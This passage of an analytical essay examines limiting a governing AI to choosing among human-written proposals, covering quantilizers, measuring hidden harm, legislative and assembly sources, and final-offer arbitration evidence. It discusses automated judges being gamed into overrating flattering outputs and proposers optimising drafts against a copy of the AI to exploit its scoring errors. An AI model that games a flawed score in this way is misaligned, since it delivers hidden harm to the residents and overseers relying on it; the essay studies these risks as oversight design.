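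More recent experiments have mostly tested related rules on language models. Yu and colleagues found that, as the number of answers grew, their penalty for unusual answers held up better against scoring errors than a soft random choice or a method that varies the number of answers at random. The penalty worked best at most menu sizes when it had about 60% to 80% of the weight and the score had the rest. It uses information about each option, whereas a quantilizer treats everything above its cut-off alike. A city could use both by removing the most unusual plans before the draw.

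### Measuring the base cost

The limit is useful only if the city can estimate the base cost, which is difficult because the worst harms are the hardest to find. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that a sample of typical outputs won't reveal the rare ones that an automated judge overrates. If one proposal in 10,000 would do 1,000,000 units of harm, the base cost is 100, but a city that reviewed 100 random proposals would miss the harm 99% of the time and estimate the base cost at zero.

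The paper tested ways to choose examples for experts to check, using clinical notes and a task that could lead a model to flatter. Retraining the judge on ordinary samples from the model did not stop the gaming of the score. Retraining it on samples from a specially designed distribution, which the paper calls an envelope, reduced the problem. A city should probably concentrate its inspections on the plans a strong optimizer would favour. If inspectors could find the flaws just by reading, they could remove the bad plans from the ten in the draw, and the city would hardly need the theorem. The theorem matters most for harms that appear only after the city has adopted a plan.

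To measure such harms, the city could draw proposals at random according to their weights, try them on a small scale, and follow the results for several years. If the worst possible harm is H and no harm appears in n trials, the city can be 95% confident that the average harm from proposals drawn this way is below about 3H/n. Suppose the worst harm is 1,000 units, q is 0.1, and the city wants the quantilizer's average hidden harm to stay below 50. The average harm from randomly drawn proposals must then be below 5, which takes about 600 harm-free trials to establish.

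Testing the quantilizer's own choices would take only about 60, because the city could check the limit of 50 directly. But because the theorem holds for any score, the longer test's result would still apply if engineers replaced the AI, as long as the proposals stayed the same. The city would have to repeat the shorter test with every new model. If the weights reflect what the government would have adopted anyway, the record of past policies could also supply some of the data for the longer test.

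Lowering q in small steps and watching the results can mislead. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true value can respond to stronger selection: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Good results with a q of 0.5 therefore don't show that 0.1 would be better.

The bound is most informative when there are many proposals with small weights, their flaws are mostly unrelated, their harms don't combine, and even the worst is fairly mild. A yearly programme of small neighbourhood projects might meet these conditions. If no project could do more than 20 units of harm, about 120 clean trials would be enough to infer that the base cost is below 0.5. With the scores used earlier, drawing from the top tenth would then guarantee a value of 90, compared with 79.5 for always taking the highest-scoring project. For policies that could do 100,000 units of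 harm, the same guarantee would require about 600,000 clean trials.

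## How well proposed policies represent human judgment

The limit in Taylor's theorem depends on how much hidden harm an ordinary proposal would do, so it matters how carefully people prepare ordinary proposals. In a legislature, much of the judgment comes after a bill is written, when other members decide which bills to drop. An AI that chose among bills as introduced would not benefit from those decisions.

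### From bill to law

By 2 December 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced 17,500 bills in the current two-year term, and 149 of them, about one in 117, had become law, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026). DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, found that only one other Congress in the past four decades had enacted fewer laws by the same point in its term. Some of the laws only rename a building or authorize a commemorative coin.

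In Britain, ministers introduce almost all legislation and largely control Parliament's time. Other members can introduce private members' bills, but few succeed, as the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* shows. An official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* (2026) lists only four from the House of Commons that had become law in the session under way that January. American states pass a much larger share of their bills, according to *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018).

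| Bills | Introduced | Share that became law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Congress, January 2025 to 2 December 2026 | 17,500 | 0.9% |
| UK private members' bills, 2010–24 | 2,516 | 4.4% |
| US states, 2018 estimate | Over 100,000 a year | Over 30% |

These figures understate how many ideas survive, because legislators often fold one bill into another. UVA Today's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* describes a report that found hundreds of bills inside larger packages in the previous Congress.

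Most bills fail without anyone voting against them. In the current Congress, 87.3% have never left committee, and only 71 have lost a floor vote. In the House of Commons, an opponent can talk about a private member's bill until the time runs out, and a single objection can stop a bill that members haven't debated. In 2018, one MP's objection blocked a bill against taking photographs up people's skirts, and the government then introduced its own legislation. A failed bill may therefore be a bad idea, or it may have had nearly everyone's support and run out of time.

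Even so, *Pivots or Partisans?* (Crosson, Lorenz and Furnas, 2025) found that, among 1,007 bills in Congress from 2007 to 2016, the 34 that became law tended to be closer to the middle of the chamber than the 853 that made no progress. The paper estimated each bill's position on a left–right scale from votes, cosponsors and the public positions of interest groups. Interest groups often take positions before any vote, so the method could place many bills that died in committee. In one pair of deficit-reduction bills, a bill to make every federal agency cut its staff by 10% within ten years was estimated to have little chance of passing, while a bill to end public funding of presidential campaigns was rated as passable.

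### Bills that nobody expects to pass

Many sponsors introduce bills they know will fail in order to send a message. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted on a bill to exclude noncitizens from the population counts used for congressional districts. *Why does Congress introduce bills never meant to become law?* (Desrochers) explains that the bill had little chance in the Senate and that President Biden had threatened to veto it.

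Party leaders have good reasons to spend time on such bills. *Rewarding Dysfunction* (Gelman, 2017) examined every bill that reached the floor of Congress from 2003 to 2012, along with interest groups' scorecards and campaign advertisements. It found that majority parties used hopeless bills to win support from allied groups, which reliably rewarded them. Gelman later identified 226 of these bills and traced their outcomes in Good Authority's *House Democrats are sending dead on arrival bills to the Senate*. Most never became law, but some were practice for enacting a law later. Democrats passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act as a message at the end of George W. Bush's presidency, and it was one of the first bills Barack Obama signed. In Roll Call's *Messaging bills are loud, but do voters hear them?*, a former congressman similarly distinguishes message bills that start a negotiation from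 those that set distant goals.

Message bills can also be sincere. LegBranch's *Honest messengers* reports that members of Congress vote much the same way on measures that can't become law as on measures that can. If so, the bills are fairly good evidence of which direction a party wants policy to go, but weaker evidence that anyone has checked the details.

Sponsors who do want a bill to pass also depart from their real wishes, giving up some of what they want for a better chance of success. Crosson and colleagues found that the most effective lawmakers introduced bills further from their own views and closer to the middle. Those lawmakers were anticipating what their colleagues would reject, and if an AI made the choice, sponsors would have to anticipate what the AI would reject instead.

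### Keeping the rejections

The theorem's limit could depend heavily on whether the base distribution accounts for which plans a legislature would reject. Suppose that 5% of the housing plans people propose each hide 1,000 units of harm, but only 1% of the plans a council would adopt do. The average hidden harm is then 50 units for a random proposal and 10 for a random adopted plan. With a q of 0.1, the limit is 500 if the base consists of proposals and 100 if it consists of plans weighted by their chance of adoption.

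Nobody seems to have measured these percentages for any legislature. The evidence from Congress is about political extremes, but a policy can be both moderate and dangerous. The flood-basin plan, for example, might appeal to both parties.

Letting the AI choose only among bills that had passed one chamber would keep some of the human judgment. Between 2007 and 2016, 15.5% of bills in Congress got that far and 2.8% became law, so the AI would have had five or six to choose from for every one that lawmakers enacted. But this limit wouldn't remove message bills, because a House majority often passes them knowing that the Senate won't.

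Legislators could instead vote on whether they would accept each proposal as law if the AI picked it. In Congress, spending five minutes on each of the 17,500 bills would fill 182 eight-hour days. At that rate, a city council could get through 100 housing plans in about a day. The vote would turn silent rejections into explicit ones, and sponsors would have to say whether they meant their bills seriously. It would also let a majority keep its opponents' ideas from reaching the AI.

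### Who decides what gets proposed

In the early 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has two faces: winning when people make a decision, and keeping an issue from coming up for decision, so that only "safe" questions remain. A person or group has the second kind of power, according to a passage FutureLearn quotes, if it "creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts". In *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner discusses this argument alongside E. E. Schattschneider's view that the most fundamental political struggle is over what to fight about.

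This is a serious problem for an AI that only chooses, because it could judge every policy on its list impartially and still serve whoever controls the list. If landlords kept rent control off a city's list, the AI would never reject rent control, so a record of its choices would show no bias towards landlords.

Some barriers to proposing a policy are written into the rules. In Britain, only ministers may introduce a bill whose main aim is to create a tax or raise public spending. An AI choosing among private members' bills would therefore find very few plans to build public housing, however many members wanted them.

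Other barriers are hard to see. Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that the idea of a "nondecision" was suggestive but not a useful tool for analysis, partly because it didn't separate covert control from a general bias in the political system. An issue might also be missing because few people care about it. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson tried to get around this difficulty by comparing similar places. The neighbouring steel cities of East Chicago and Gary, in Indiana, both had dirty air, but East Chicago acted in 1949 and Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to the reputation of U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary and hardly had to lobby. A city could run a rough version of this test by asking a random sample of residents about their worst housing problems and checking which of those problems no proposal addresses.

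The best-known evidence on unequal influence concerns which policies governments adopt. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with surveys of people at different incomes. The government adopted 18% of the changes that about one in five affluent Americans favoured, and 45% of those that four in five favoured. The views of people with average incomes made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for the affluent and interest groups.

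Later critics found that middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on about 90% of these policies, and that the affluent won only slightly more than half of the disagreements. Middle-income people therefore often got what they wanted, though perhaps only because richer people wanted it too. Neither result covers policies that pollsters never asked about, so the data can't show how unequal income groups are in their ability to get policies onto the agenda.

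### Bills that interest groups write

A legislator who introduces a bill may not have written it. Companies, campaign groups and associations publish model bills, which legislators can copy and adapt.

In 2019, *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million bills with known templates. They found more than 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that were almost entirely copies, and more than 2,100 of these had become law.

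Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, did something similar, comparing 1,804 state and federal bills about artificial intelligence from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three templates. They split each bill into sentences, ignored those with fewer than ten words, and measured how much editing it would take to turn one sentence into another. They counted a bill as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences had a match of 80% or better.

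| Source of the template | Highly similar bills | Where legislators introduced them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 12 | Congress and four states |
| Workday, a human resources software company | 9 | States only |
| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) | 4 | States only |

Together, these matches make up about 1.4% of the sample. An earlier news investigation had found six state bills similar to the Workday template, and the method found five of those and one more. Bills resembling the template became rarer in 2025, perhaps because of press coverage and opposition.

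The true share of borrowed bills is probably higher. Pham and colleagues searched for only three templates, examined only the latest version of each bill, and cut long bills down to the parts about AI. Sentence matching also misses bills that borrow an idea but reword it, and a language model can now reword a bill in seconds.

A city may take 20 similar bills as evidence that 20 legislators independently reached the same conclusion, when one organization reached it and 20 legislators agreed to sponsor its bill. A model bill can still be good, since specialists may have drafted it more carefully than a busy legislator could. Both companies and civil rights groups use model bills. The American Civil Liberties Union, which published the analysis by Pham and colleagues, had endorsed one of the matching bills.

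The city also can't assume that the legislative process removes such bills. *IG Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* analyses a mathematical model in which a legislator either accepts a draft from a friendly interest group or uses its own resources to write one. The friendly group and a hostile one then spend money to pass or block the bill. In the model, the friendly group offers a draft only when it expects weak opposition, so its drafts usually pass and the legislator's own bills usually fail. The newspapers' figures don't show such an advantage. About 21% of the copied bills became law, compared with the average of over 30% that Eidelman and colleagues give for state bills in general, though the two counts cover different kinds of bill. In either case, an interest group's harmful bill can become law because nobody noticed the harm and organized against it.

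### Party manifestos and expert bodies

A party has more reason to mean what it says in its manifesto than a sponsor does in a message bill, because the party may have to govern. Robert Thomson, Terry Royed and colleagues (2017) followed more than 20,000 election pledges in 12 countries and found that parties governing alone kept most of theirs. The winning party's pledges are therefore close to the kind of base Taylor suggests.

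But voters choose a whole manifesto, and a party can win with pledges that most voters dislike. Suppose a party makes three pledges and each voter backs it if they agree with at least two.

| Share of voters | Housing pledge | Tax pledge | Transport pledge | Vote for the party? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Yes |
| 20% | Agree | Disagree | Agree | Yes |
| 20% | Disagree | Agree | Agree | Yes |
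| 40% | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | No |

A party can win 60% of the vote even though 60% of voters oppose each of its pledges, a result known as Ostrogorski's paradox. In that case, an AI that picked any pledge from the winning manifesto would adopt a policy that most voters oppose, and it couldn't discover this from the election result.

Expert bodies are better at finding out what a policy would do. A panel of hydrologists would probably have noticed the flood basin. But hydrologists can't tell from their expertise how much flood risk residents would accept in exchange for lower rents, and a panel that recommends a plan has to assume an answer. Experts may be more useful for checking proposals than for supplying them. In the Netherlands, a government economics bureau has calculated the effects of party programmes since the 1986 election, while the parties decide what to propose.

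### Two citizens' assemblies

The Irish citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members, chosen to reflect the population, and a judge as chair. Parliament set its topics, which included the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In April 2017, after five weekends on the subject, 87% of voting members wanted to change the ban, and 64% supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy.

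A parliamentary committee then reviewed the recommendations. It accepted the main one but dropped another, which would have allowed abortion for serious foetal abnormalities that weren't fatal. The government published an outline of the law it planned to pass, and in May 2018, 66.4% of voters supported lifting the ban. Other recommendations had less effect. The assembly also favoured fixed-term parliaments, but no government has put that to a referendum.

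The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members and met from October 2019 to June 2020. The government asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". It did not ask them whether that was the right target. Lawyers helped them turn their ideas into legal text. The members produced 149 proposals and voted down only one in the final round, for a shorter working week.

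President Emmanuel Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He rejected three straight away, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The environmental news site Reporterre calculated in 2021 that the government had adopted about 10% of the proposals unchanged. The government, which counted partial adoption, gave a much higher figure. When the members met again to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

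The speed limit shows how hard it is to interpret an assembly's support. About 60% of the members voted for it, while a poll at the time found roughly three quarters of the public against it. Chance in the lottery can't explain the gap, since a random group of 150 would differ from the public by more than eight percentage points only about one time in 20. The members may have changed their minds after studying the evidence, and the public might have done the same if it had studied the evidence too. Or the people who agreed to give up several weekends for the climate may have cared more about it from the start.

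### Choosing a source

Citizens' assemblies come closest to representing considered public judgment, if that means what a cross-section of the public would support after hearing the evidence and discussing it. Ireland provides better evidence for this than France because a referendum tested the Irish assembly's main conclusion. But Ireland is only one case, and the assembly was considering a moral question that many voters had thought about for decades. Most housing plans will never get that much attention.

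If the aim is instead a base distribution of policies that people would have adopted anyway, government bills and the winning party's pledges are better sources. Ordinary bills in Congress do badly on both measures, since most have had neither a public hearing nor a serious chance of becoming law. They are numerous and varied, though, which gives a quantilizer more to draw from.

A city could combine the sources by letting parties, agencies and residents write housing plans, having experts check them for dangers, and asking an assembly to reject the ones it finds unacceptable. A raw list of plans wouldn't include those rejections. Someone would still have to set the assembly's question, but it doesn't have to be the government. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens has picked the topics for new assemblies since 2019. Its members are chosen by lot from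 people who served in earlier assemblies.

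## How proposers adapt to a selector they can predict

Lawmakers who want a bill to pass write it with their colleagues in mind, and people proposing policies to a governing AI would similarly adapt their proposals to the AI. The effect on the menu of policies would depend largely on how many people could propose and how well they could predict the AI's choice.

### One proposer and a bad fallback

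The simplest case has a single proposer. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a public agency that proposes a budget to voters and wants as much money as it can get. Voters can accept or reject the budget but can't amend it. If they reject it, a fallback budget that the agency doesn't set takes effect. The agency therefore asks for the largest budget that a majority likes at least as much as the fallback.

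Suppose the deciding voter would ideally spend 100, and dislikes spending too much exactly as much as spending too little.

| Fallback budget | Largest budget the voter accepts |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 160 |
| 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 |

The worse the fallback, the more the agency gets. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department offers three voters a replacement for an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that all three voters would have preferred something cheaper. Romer and Rosenthal warned that zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify all their spending from scratch, could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to discipline, because it sets their fallback budget at zero.

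A 1987 change in Oregon's school funding rules provided a test. Before then, many school districts had little or no fallback funding if voters rejected a proposed school tax. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

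A governing AI could be in the same position as these voters. In a city with a severe housing shortage, doing nothing is a bad fallback, so a developer who submitted the only plan could add profitable extras until the AI barely preferred the plan to doing nothing. The developer could do this even if the AI scored plans perfectly. The city could protect itself by setting a better fallback, such as a modest building programme that starts automatically if the AI rejects every plan, or by letting rivals submit plans.

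Competition can restrain a greedy proposer even when people propose one at a time. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) analysed a procedure for choosing a policy that lies along a line, such as a tax rate. In each round, a randomly chosen member of a group proposes a policy, and the group votes between it and the winner of the previous round, or the current policy in the first round. Only the last winner takes effect. The last proposer proposes the policy closest to their own favourite that a majority will accept. Earlier proposers know that the last proposer may be an opponent, so unless their own views are extreme, they propose the median voter's favourite, which no later proposal can beat. Two rounds are often enough to reach it.

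If an AI took the voters' place, the same reasoning would lead most early proposers to offer the AI's favourite policy. That would be good if the AI were right about what is best. If it were wrong, competition would lead proposers to offer the policy the AI mistakenly prefers instead of the one that suits them.

### Final-offer arbitration

Final-offer arbitration is the closest human precedent for an AI that only chooses among proposals. When a union and an employer can't agree on pay, each submits an offer, and an arbitrator must impose one of the two without changing it. Some versions let the arbitrator choose separately on each issue. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any award.

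*The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos 2005) traces final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer, to a 1966 proposal by Carl Stevens. Critics of conventional arbitration feared that arbitrators would split the difference, which would reward both sides for making extreme demands. Under Stevens's rule, an extreme offer will probably lose. Major League Baseball uses the rule for salaries, and the United States has used it since 2022 for some disputed medical bills.

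The standard model shows how far apart the two offers will be. Call the employer's offer e and the union's offer u. The arbitrator has an ideal pay rise in mind and picks whichever offer is closer to it. Neither side knows this ideal, but both believe that it follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The employer wins if the ideal is below the midpoint of the two offers. If P is the probability of that, the average pay rise is:

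P × e + (1 − P) × u

Suppose the union raises its offer by one small unit. It gains that unit whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − P. But the midpoint also rises by half a unit, so the union's chance of winning falls by f/2, where f is the height of the bell curve at the midpoint. Each win that it loses in this way costs it the whole gap between the offers, u − e. At the union's best offer, the gain and the loss are equal:

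1 − P = f × (u − e) / 2

The employer faces the same trade-off in reverse:

P = f × (u − e) / 2

The right-hand sides are identical, so P must be one half. Each side wins half the time, and the midpoint of the offers is m. The gap is then 1/f. The height of a bell curve at its centre is 1/(s√(2π)), so:

u − e = s√(2π) ≈ 2.5s

Each offer is therefore about 1.25 standard deviations from the arbitrator's expected ideal. This result assumes that both sides care only about the average pay rise, but *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2012) shows that it holds approximately for a reasonable range of attitudes to risk.

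In *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, Brams and Merrill (1983) found that for most common distributions the offers stay at least two standard deviations apart, so the rule may not bring the two sides together as Stevens had hoped. A reply, *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"*, argued that the rule works very well if arbitrators decide differently. For a governing AI, it matters more that the gap depends on s. The better the two sides can predict the arbitrator, the closer both offers come to the arbitrator's ideal.

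### Proposals that copy the AI's mistakes

An AI may be much easier to predict than a human arbitrator. Proposers might have access to the same model or to years of its past choices. They could test a draft thousands of times before submitting it.

Suppose the city has to decide how many homes to build around the flood basin. Up to 100 would be safe. The AI's score leaves out flooding, so it is highest at 600. A developer wants to build as many homes as possible there, and a residents' group wants as few as possible. If both know that the AI's ideal is probably around 600, the arbitration model predicts these proposals:

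| Standard deviation of their beliefs | Residents' proposal | Developer's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 homes | 99 | 1,101 |
| 200 homes | 349 | 851 |
| 40 homes | 550 | 650 |
| 0 | 600 | 600 |

The residents propose a safe plan when the AI is hard to predict. If they can predict it perfectly, they instead propose building 600 homes on land that floods, because the AI would choose the developer's plan over anything much smaller. Every option then contains the AI's error, even though people wrote all of them and the residents never wanted the homes.

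Making the AI less predictable doesn't correct the error, since the average number of homes built is 600 in every row of the table. With a standard deviation of 400, the city gets a safe plan half the time and 1,101 homes the other half. That is an improvement if the harm is about the same for any number of homes above 100. If the harm rises in proportion to the excess, it makes almost no difference, and if the harm rises faster than that, it makes things worse. The advantage of an unpredictable AI is that a safe plan stays on the menu, so it might still be chosen through an official's veto or a random draw.

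Real menus have more than two plans, and the plans differ in more than one way, but the same problem can arise through trial and error. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a flaw that gives it a top score but would do 1,000 units of hidden harm. In one city, each of 100 proposers writes and submits one draft. In another, each proposer writes 50 drafts, runs them through a copy of the AI, and submits the one that scores highest.

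| | One draft each | Best of 50 drafts each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of flawed plans on the menu | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Average hidden cost of a plan on the menu | 1 | 49 |
| Chance of adopting a flawed plan in a random draw from the top ten | 1% | 49% |
| Chance of adopting a flawed plan if the highest score wins | 10% | 99% |

The second city has a menu of 100 plans, but its proposers have searched through 5,000. Restricting the AI to human proposals was meant to stop it from searching widely for plans its score overrates, but here the proposers do that search for it. They don't need to know the score is flawed, since they see only that some drafts score better.

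Taylor's theorem still holds in the second city. With a q of 0.1, the average hidden cost can't exceed ten times the base average of 49. But the theorem takes the base distribution as given, and here that distribution depends on the AI. A city that measured the average hidden cost of ordinary proposals before it installed the AI could find that it rose nearly fiftyfold afterwards. The city would also have to measure again each time engineers replaced the AI, because proposers would start looking for plans that the new one overrates.

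### Objections

The residents' group might refuse to submit an insincere proposal. In the model it cares only about the number of homes, so it would submit one to get 550 homes instead of 650. A real group has members who joined to protect the basin, and proposing to build there would make it harder for the group to object later. The group might prefer to lose with an honest plan. Honest plans would then stay on the menu, but an AI that always chose the highest-scoring plan would never choose them.

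Proposers may also misjudge the AI. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (2015) cites work by David Dickinson showing that optimism drives offers apart, because each side overestimates how much the arbitrator agrees with it. Such overconfidence would keep some variety among the proposals, but it would probably fade as proposers gained experience, and faster if they could test their drafts.

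A more hopeful objection is that the AI can learn from the proposals. *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, by Kong, Silveira and Tang, models a union and an employer who both know something about local conditions that the arbitrator doesn't. Their offers lie on either side of their own best estimate of the right pay rise, so the arbitrator can work out that estimate from the offers and take it into account. Similarly, if every plan avoided a cheap piece of land, an AI could infer that something was wrong with the land.

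But the model assumes that the arbitrator's errors average out to zero. The parties' best guess about the arbitrator's opinion is then also their best guess about the truth, so they lose nothing by following the truth. This no longer holds if the AI always overrates building in the basin. Proposers who know about the error do better by following the AI's opinion than the truth, so the AI could no longer learn of the error from their proposals.

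The AI might even become more confident in its mistake. Bazerman and Farber (1985), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, asked practising arbitrators to decide 25 hypothetical cases under conventional arbitration. The arbitrators gave the offers more weight when they were close together and relied more on the facts when they were far apart. This is sensible if close offers mean that both sides see the facts the same way. But if the offers are close because both sides have studied the arbitrator, their agreement is not evidence about the facts. An AI with the same habit would treat the developer's and the residents' matching proposals as confirmation that 600 homes was right.

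The city could keep the score secret, but each public choice would reveal a little more about it, and anyone with inside knowledge would have an advantage until the others caught up. Adding random noise to the AI's ideal would spread the proposals out, but they would still centre on the error. Choosing at random among several different AIs would help more if they made different mistakes.

New Jersey had a version of this for its arbitrators. Each side received the same list of seven names, struck out up to three and ranked the rest, so an arbitrator with a known bias towards one side got little work. The city could let developers and residents strike AIs from a list in the same way. This would remove an AI that favoured either group, but not an error that neither group had noticed or that both were happy to exploit.

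### Evidence from New Jersey

New Jersey used final-offer arbitration by default for police and firefighters' pay disputes from 1978 to 1995, which gives economists a long record of people adapting to a selector. Ashenfelter and Dahl collected 896 cases and focused mainly on the lawyers and other specialists the two sides hired to prepare and present their offers.

| Who hired a specialist | Share of cases | Employer's win rate |
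| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side | 7% | 41% |
| Union only | 31% | 19% |
| Employer only | 10% | 71% |
| Both sides | 52% | 45% |

Ashenfelter and Dahl found that hiring a specialist raised a side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points, even after they accounted for the year and the size of the town. When both sides hired one, the effects cancelled out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by hiring a specialist whatever the other does, but if both do, they get roughly the same result as if neither had and must also pay the fees. The share of cases in which both sides had specialists rose from 31% in 1978 to 82% by the end of the period.

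*Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2005), an earlier version of the study, suggests that the specialists may at first have helped by correcting their clients' overconfidence. Later they seem to have been useful mainly for influencing the arbitrator. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) adds that an agreement not to hire lawyers would have been cheaper and apparently wouldn't have changed the outcomes.

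A governing AI would probably create a similar profession of people who know what it rewards. Judging by the New Jersey figures, the worst period for fairness would be the early years, when only some proposers had such help. A residents' group without a specialist could lose to a developer with one even if the group's plan were better. The city could reduce this advantage by giving everyone free access to a copy of the AI, but that would also let everyone search it for errors.

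The gap between the two sides' offers also shrank over the years, as the model implies it would if they were learning to predict the arbitrators. The typical gap was 2.1 percentage points when neither side had a specialist and 1.5 when both did. This is fairly weak evidence, because other things changed as specialists became common, including the general level of pay rises. The model also wrongly predicts that each side wins half the time, when employers won only 39% of cases.

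Kong and colleagues explain the imbalance by the unions' greater fear of losing, which led them to make more moderate offers. Using 586 of the same cases, they estimate that unions asked for an average rise of 8.05%, while a union indifferent to risk would have asked for 8.73%. They report in their appendix that asking for one percentage point more, with the employer's offer unchanged, reduced a union's chance of winning by roughly five percentage points.

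In 1996 New Jersey made conventional arbitration the default, so arbitrators could write their own awards. Kong and colleagues used their model to simulate how 119 cases decided under the new rule would have gone under the old one.

| | Final-offer (simulated) | Conventional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap between the offers, in percentage points | 0.92 | 2.48 |
| Average distance of the award from the ideal, in percentage points | 0.35 | 0.19 |

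(The offers in the second column are real, but the distances in both columns come from the model, since nobody can observe the ideal pay rise.)

The first row supports the view that proposers move towards a selector who can't alter their proposals. Kong and colleagues also estimate that arbitrators learned more than twice as much about the parties' private knowledge from final offers as from conventional ones. Even so, the awards ended up further from the ideal, because the arbitrator had to choose one of the two offers and the extra information didn't make up for that restriction.

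This is a reason not to limit an AI to choosing, at least where its judgment is good. But the model again assumes that arbitrators make no systematic errors, and such errors are the main reason for restricting a governing AI. The result therefore gives some idea of the restriction's downside when the selector is sound, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm the restriction would prevent if the selector made systematic errors.

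### Laboratory comparisons

Most experiments on arbitration have tested which rule leads more people to settle without an arbitrator. In *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004), 48 pairs of students bargained over $2 in each of 20 rounds by choosing a number. One student earned more when the number was high, and the other when it was low. If they disagreed, a computer arbitrated, with an ideal number drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 60. The students saw 100 earlier draws, so they could form a good idea of what the computer would do. The predicted final offers were 425 and 575, 2.5 standard deviations apart.

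Dickinson also tried "combined" arbitration, which Brams and Merrill had designed to make the two offers converge completely. If the arbitrator's ideal lies between the offers, the closer offer wins. If it lies outside them, the arbitrator imposes the ideal. In theory both sides should offer exactly 500, leaving nothing to dispute, but this rule produced the most disputes and conventional arbitration the fewest. Dickinson attributes this to the students' optimism about the arbitrator, even though they had the same 100 numbers in front of them. Proposers may therefore converge less than the theory predicts, even when the selector's habits are public.

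Kritikos found the opposite ranking when people acted as the arbitrators. About 10% of negotiations ended in dispute when there was no arbitrator, only slightly more did under final-offer arbitration, and a third did under conventional arbitration. Kritikos argues that a computer drawing awards at random removes the main problem with conventional arbitration, because nobody can sway it by making an extreme demand.

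It also seems to matter whether the two sides negotiate before or after submitting their final offers. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, gave one side private information about the case. When the two sides negotiated first and submitted offers only if the talks failed, the dispute rate was 15 percentage points higher under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. When they submitted offers first and then negotiated, it was 4 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish the two rules. Earlier experiments, which found dispute rates 5 to 12 points higher under final-offer arbitration, had mostly had the two sides negotiate first.

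For a governing AI, what people propose matters more than how often they settle, and Kritikos reports the most relevant result on this. Fewer than half of negotiations ended in an equal split with no arbitrator, but 80% did under final-offer arbitration, because the bargainers adjusted to the award they expected. Kritikos quotes the economist Vincent Crawford's 1979 objection that negotiators under this rule "reveal their perceptions of the arbitrator" instead of showing what they want. This was harmless in the experiment because an equal split was a reasonable outcome.

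No experiment here used an arbitrator with a known systematic error, so the claim that proposers would copy an AI's mistakes remains an inference. A city could test this claim before giving an AI any power. It would ask 200 people for housing plans, tell half that the council will choose among the plans and half that the AI will, and give the second group access to the AI's scores. Inspectors who didn't know which group had written each plan would look for harms that the AI's scores leave out. If the second group's plans were no worse, the concern would be much weaker, at least for harms that inspectors can find.

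### Withdrawing a proposal

Proposers can also influence a choice by deciding whether to submit a plan. *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2013) describes a theorem by Bhaskar Dutta and colleagues about elections in which candidates care who wins. If a voting rule elects any candidate whom every voter ranks first, and does not simply follow one voter, then in at least one election a candidate can get a better result by dropping out.

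Lang and colleagues give an example in which seven voters score four candidates using the Borda count. Each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to their second, one to their third and none to their last. If candidate D drops out, each voter gives two points to their first choice among the other three, one to their second and none to their last.

| Candidate | Points if all four stand | Points if D drops out |
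| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 7 |
| D | 10 | – |

C wins if all four candidates stand, but A wins if D drops out, even though no voter has changed their mind. D prefers A to C, so D should leave the race.

Proposers can't change the outcome by withholding a losing plan if the AI gives each plan a fixed score and picks the highest, because removing that plan doesn't change the other scores. In the theorem's terms, the AI is the one voter whose ranking the rule follows. The problem returns if the AI combines the rankings of many residents or judges each plan by comparing it with the others. The city then has to choose between an AI that follows its own fixed scores, even when they are wrong, and one that takes residents' views into account but gives proposers a reason to withhold plans.

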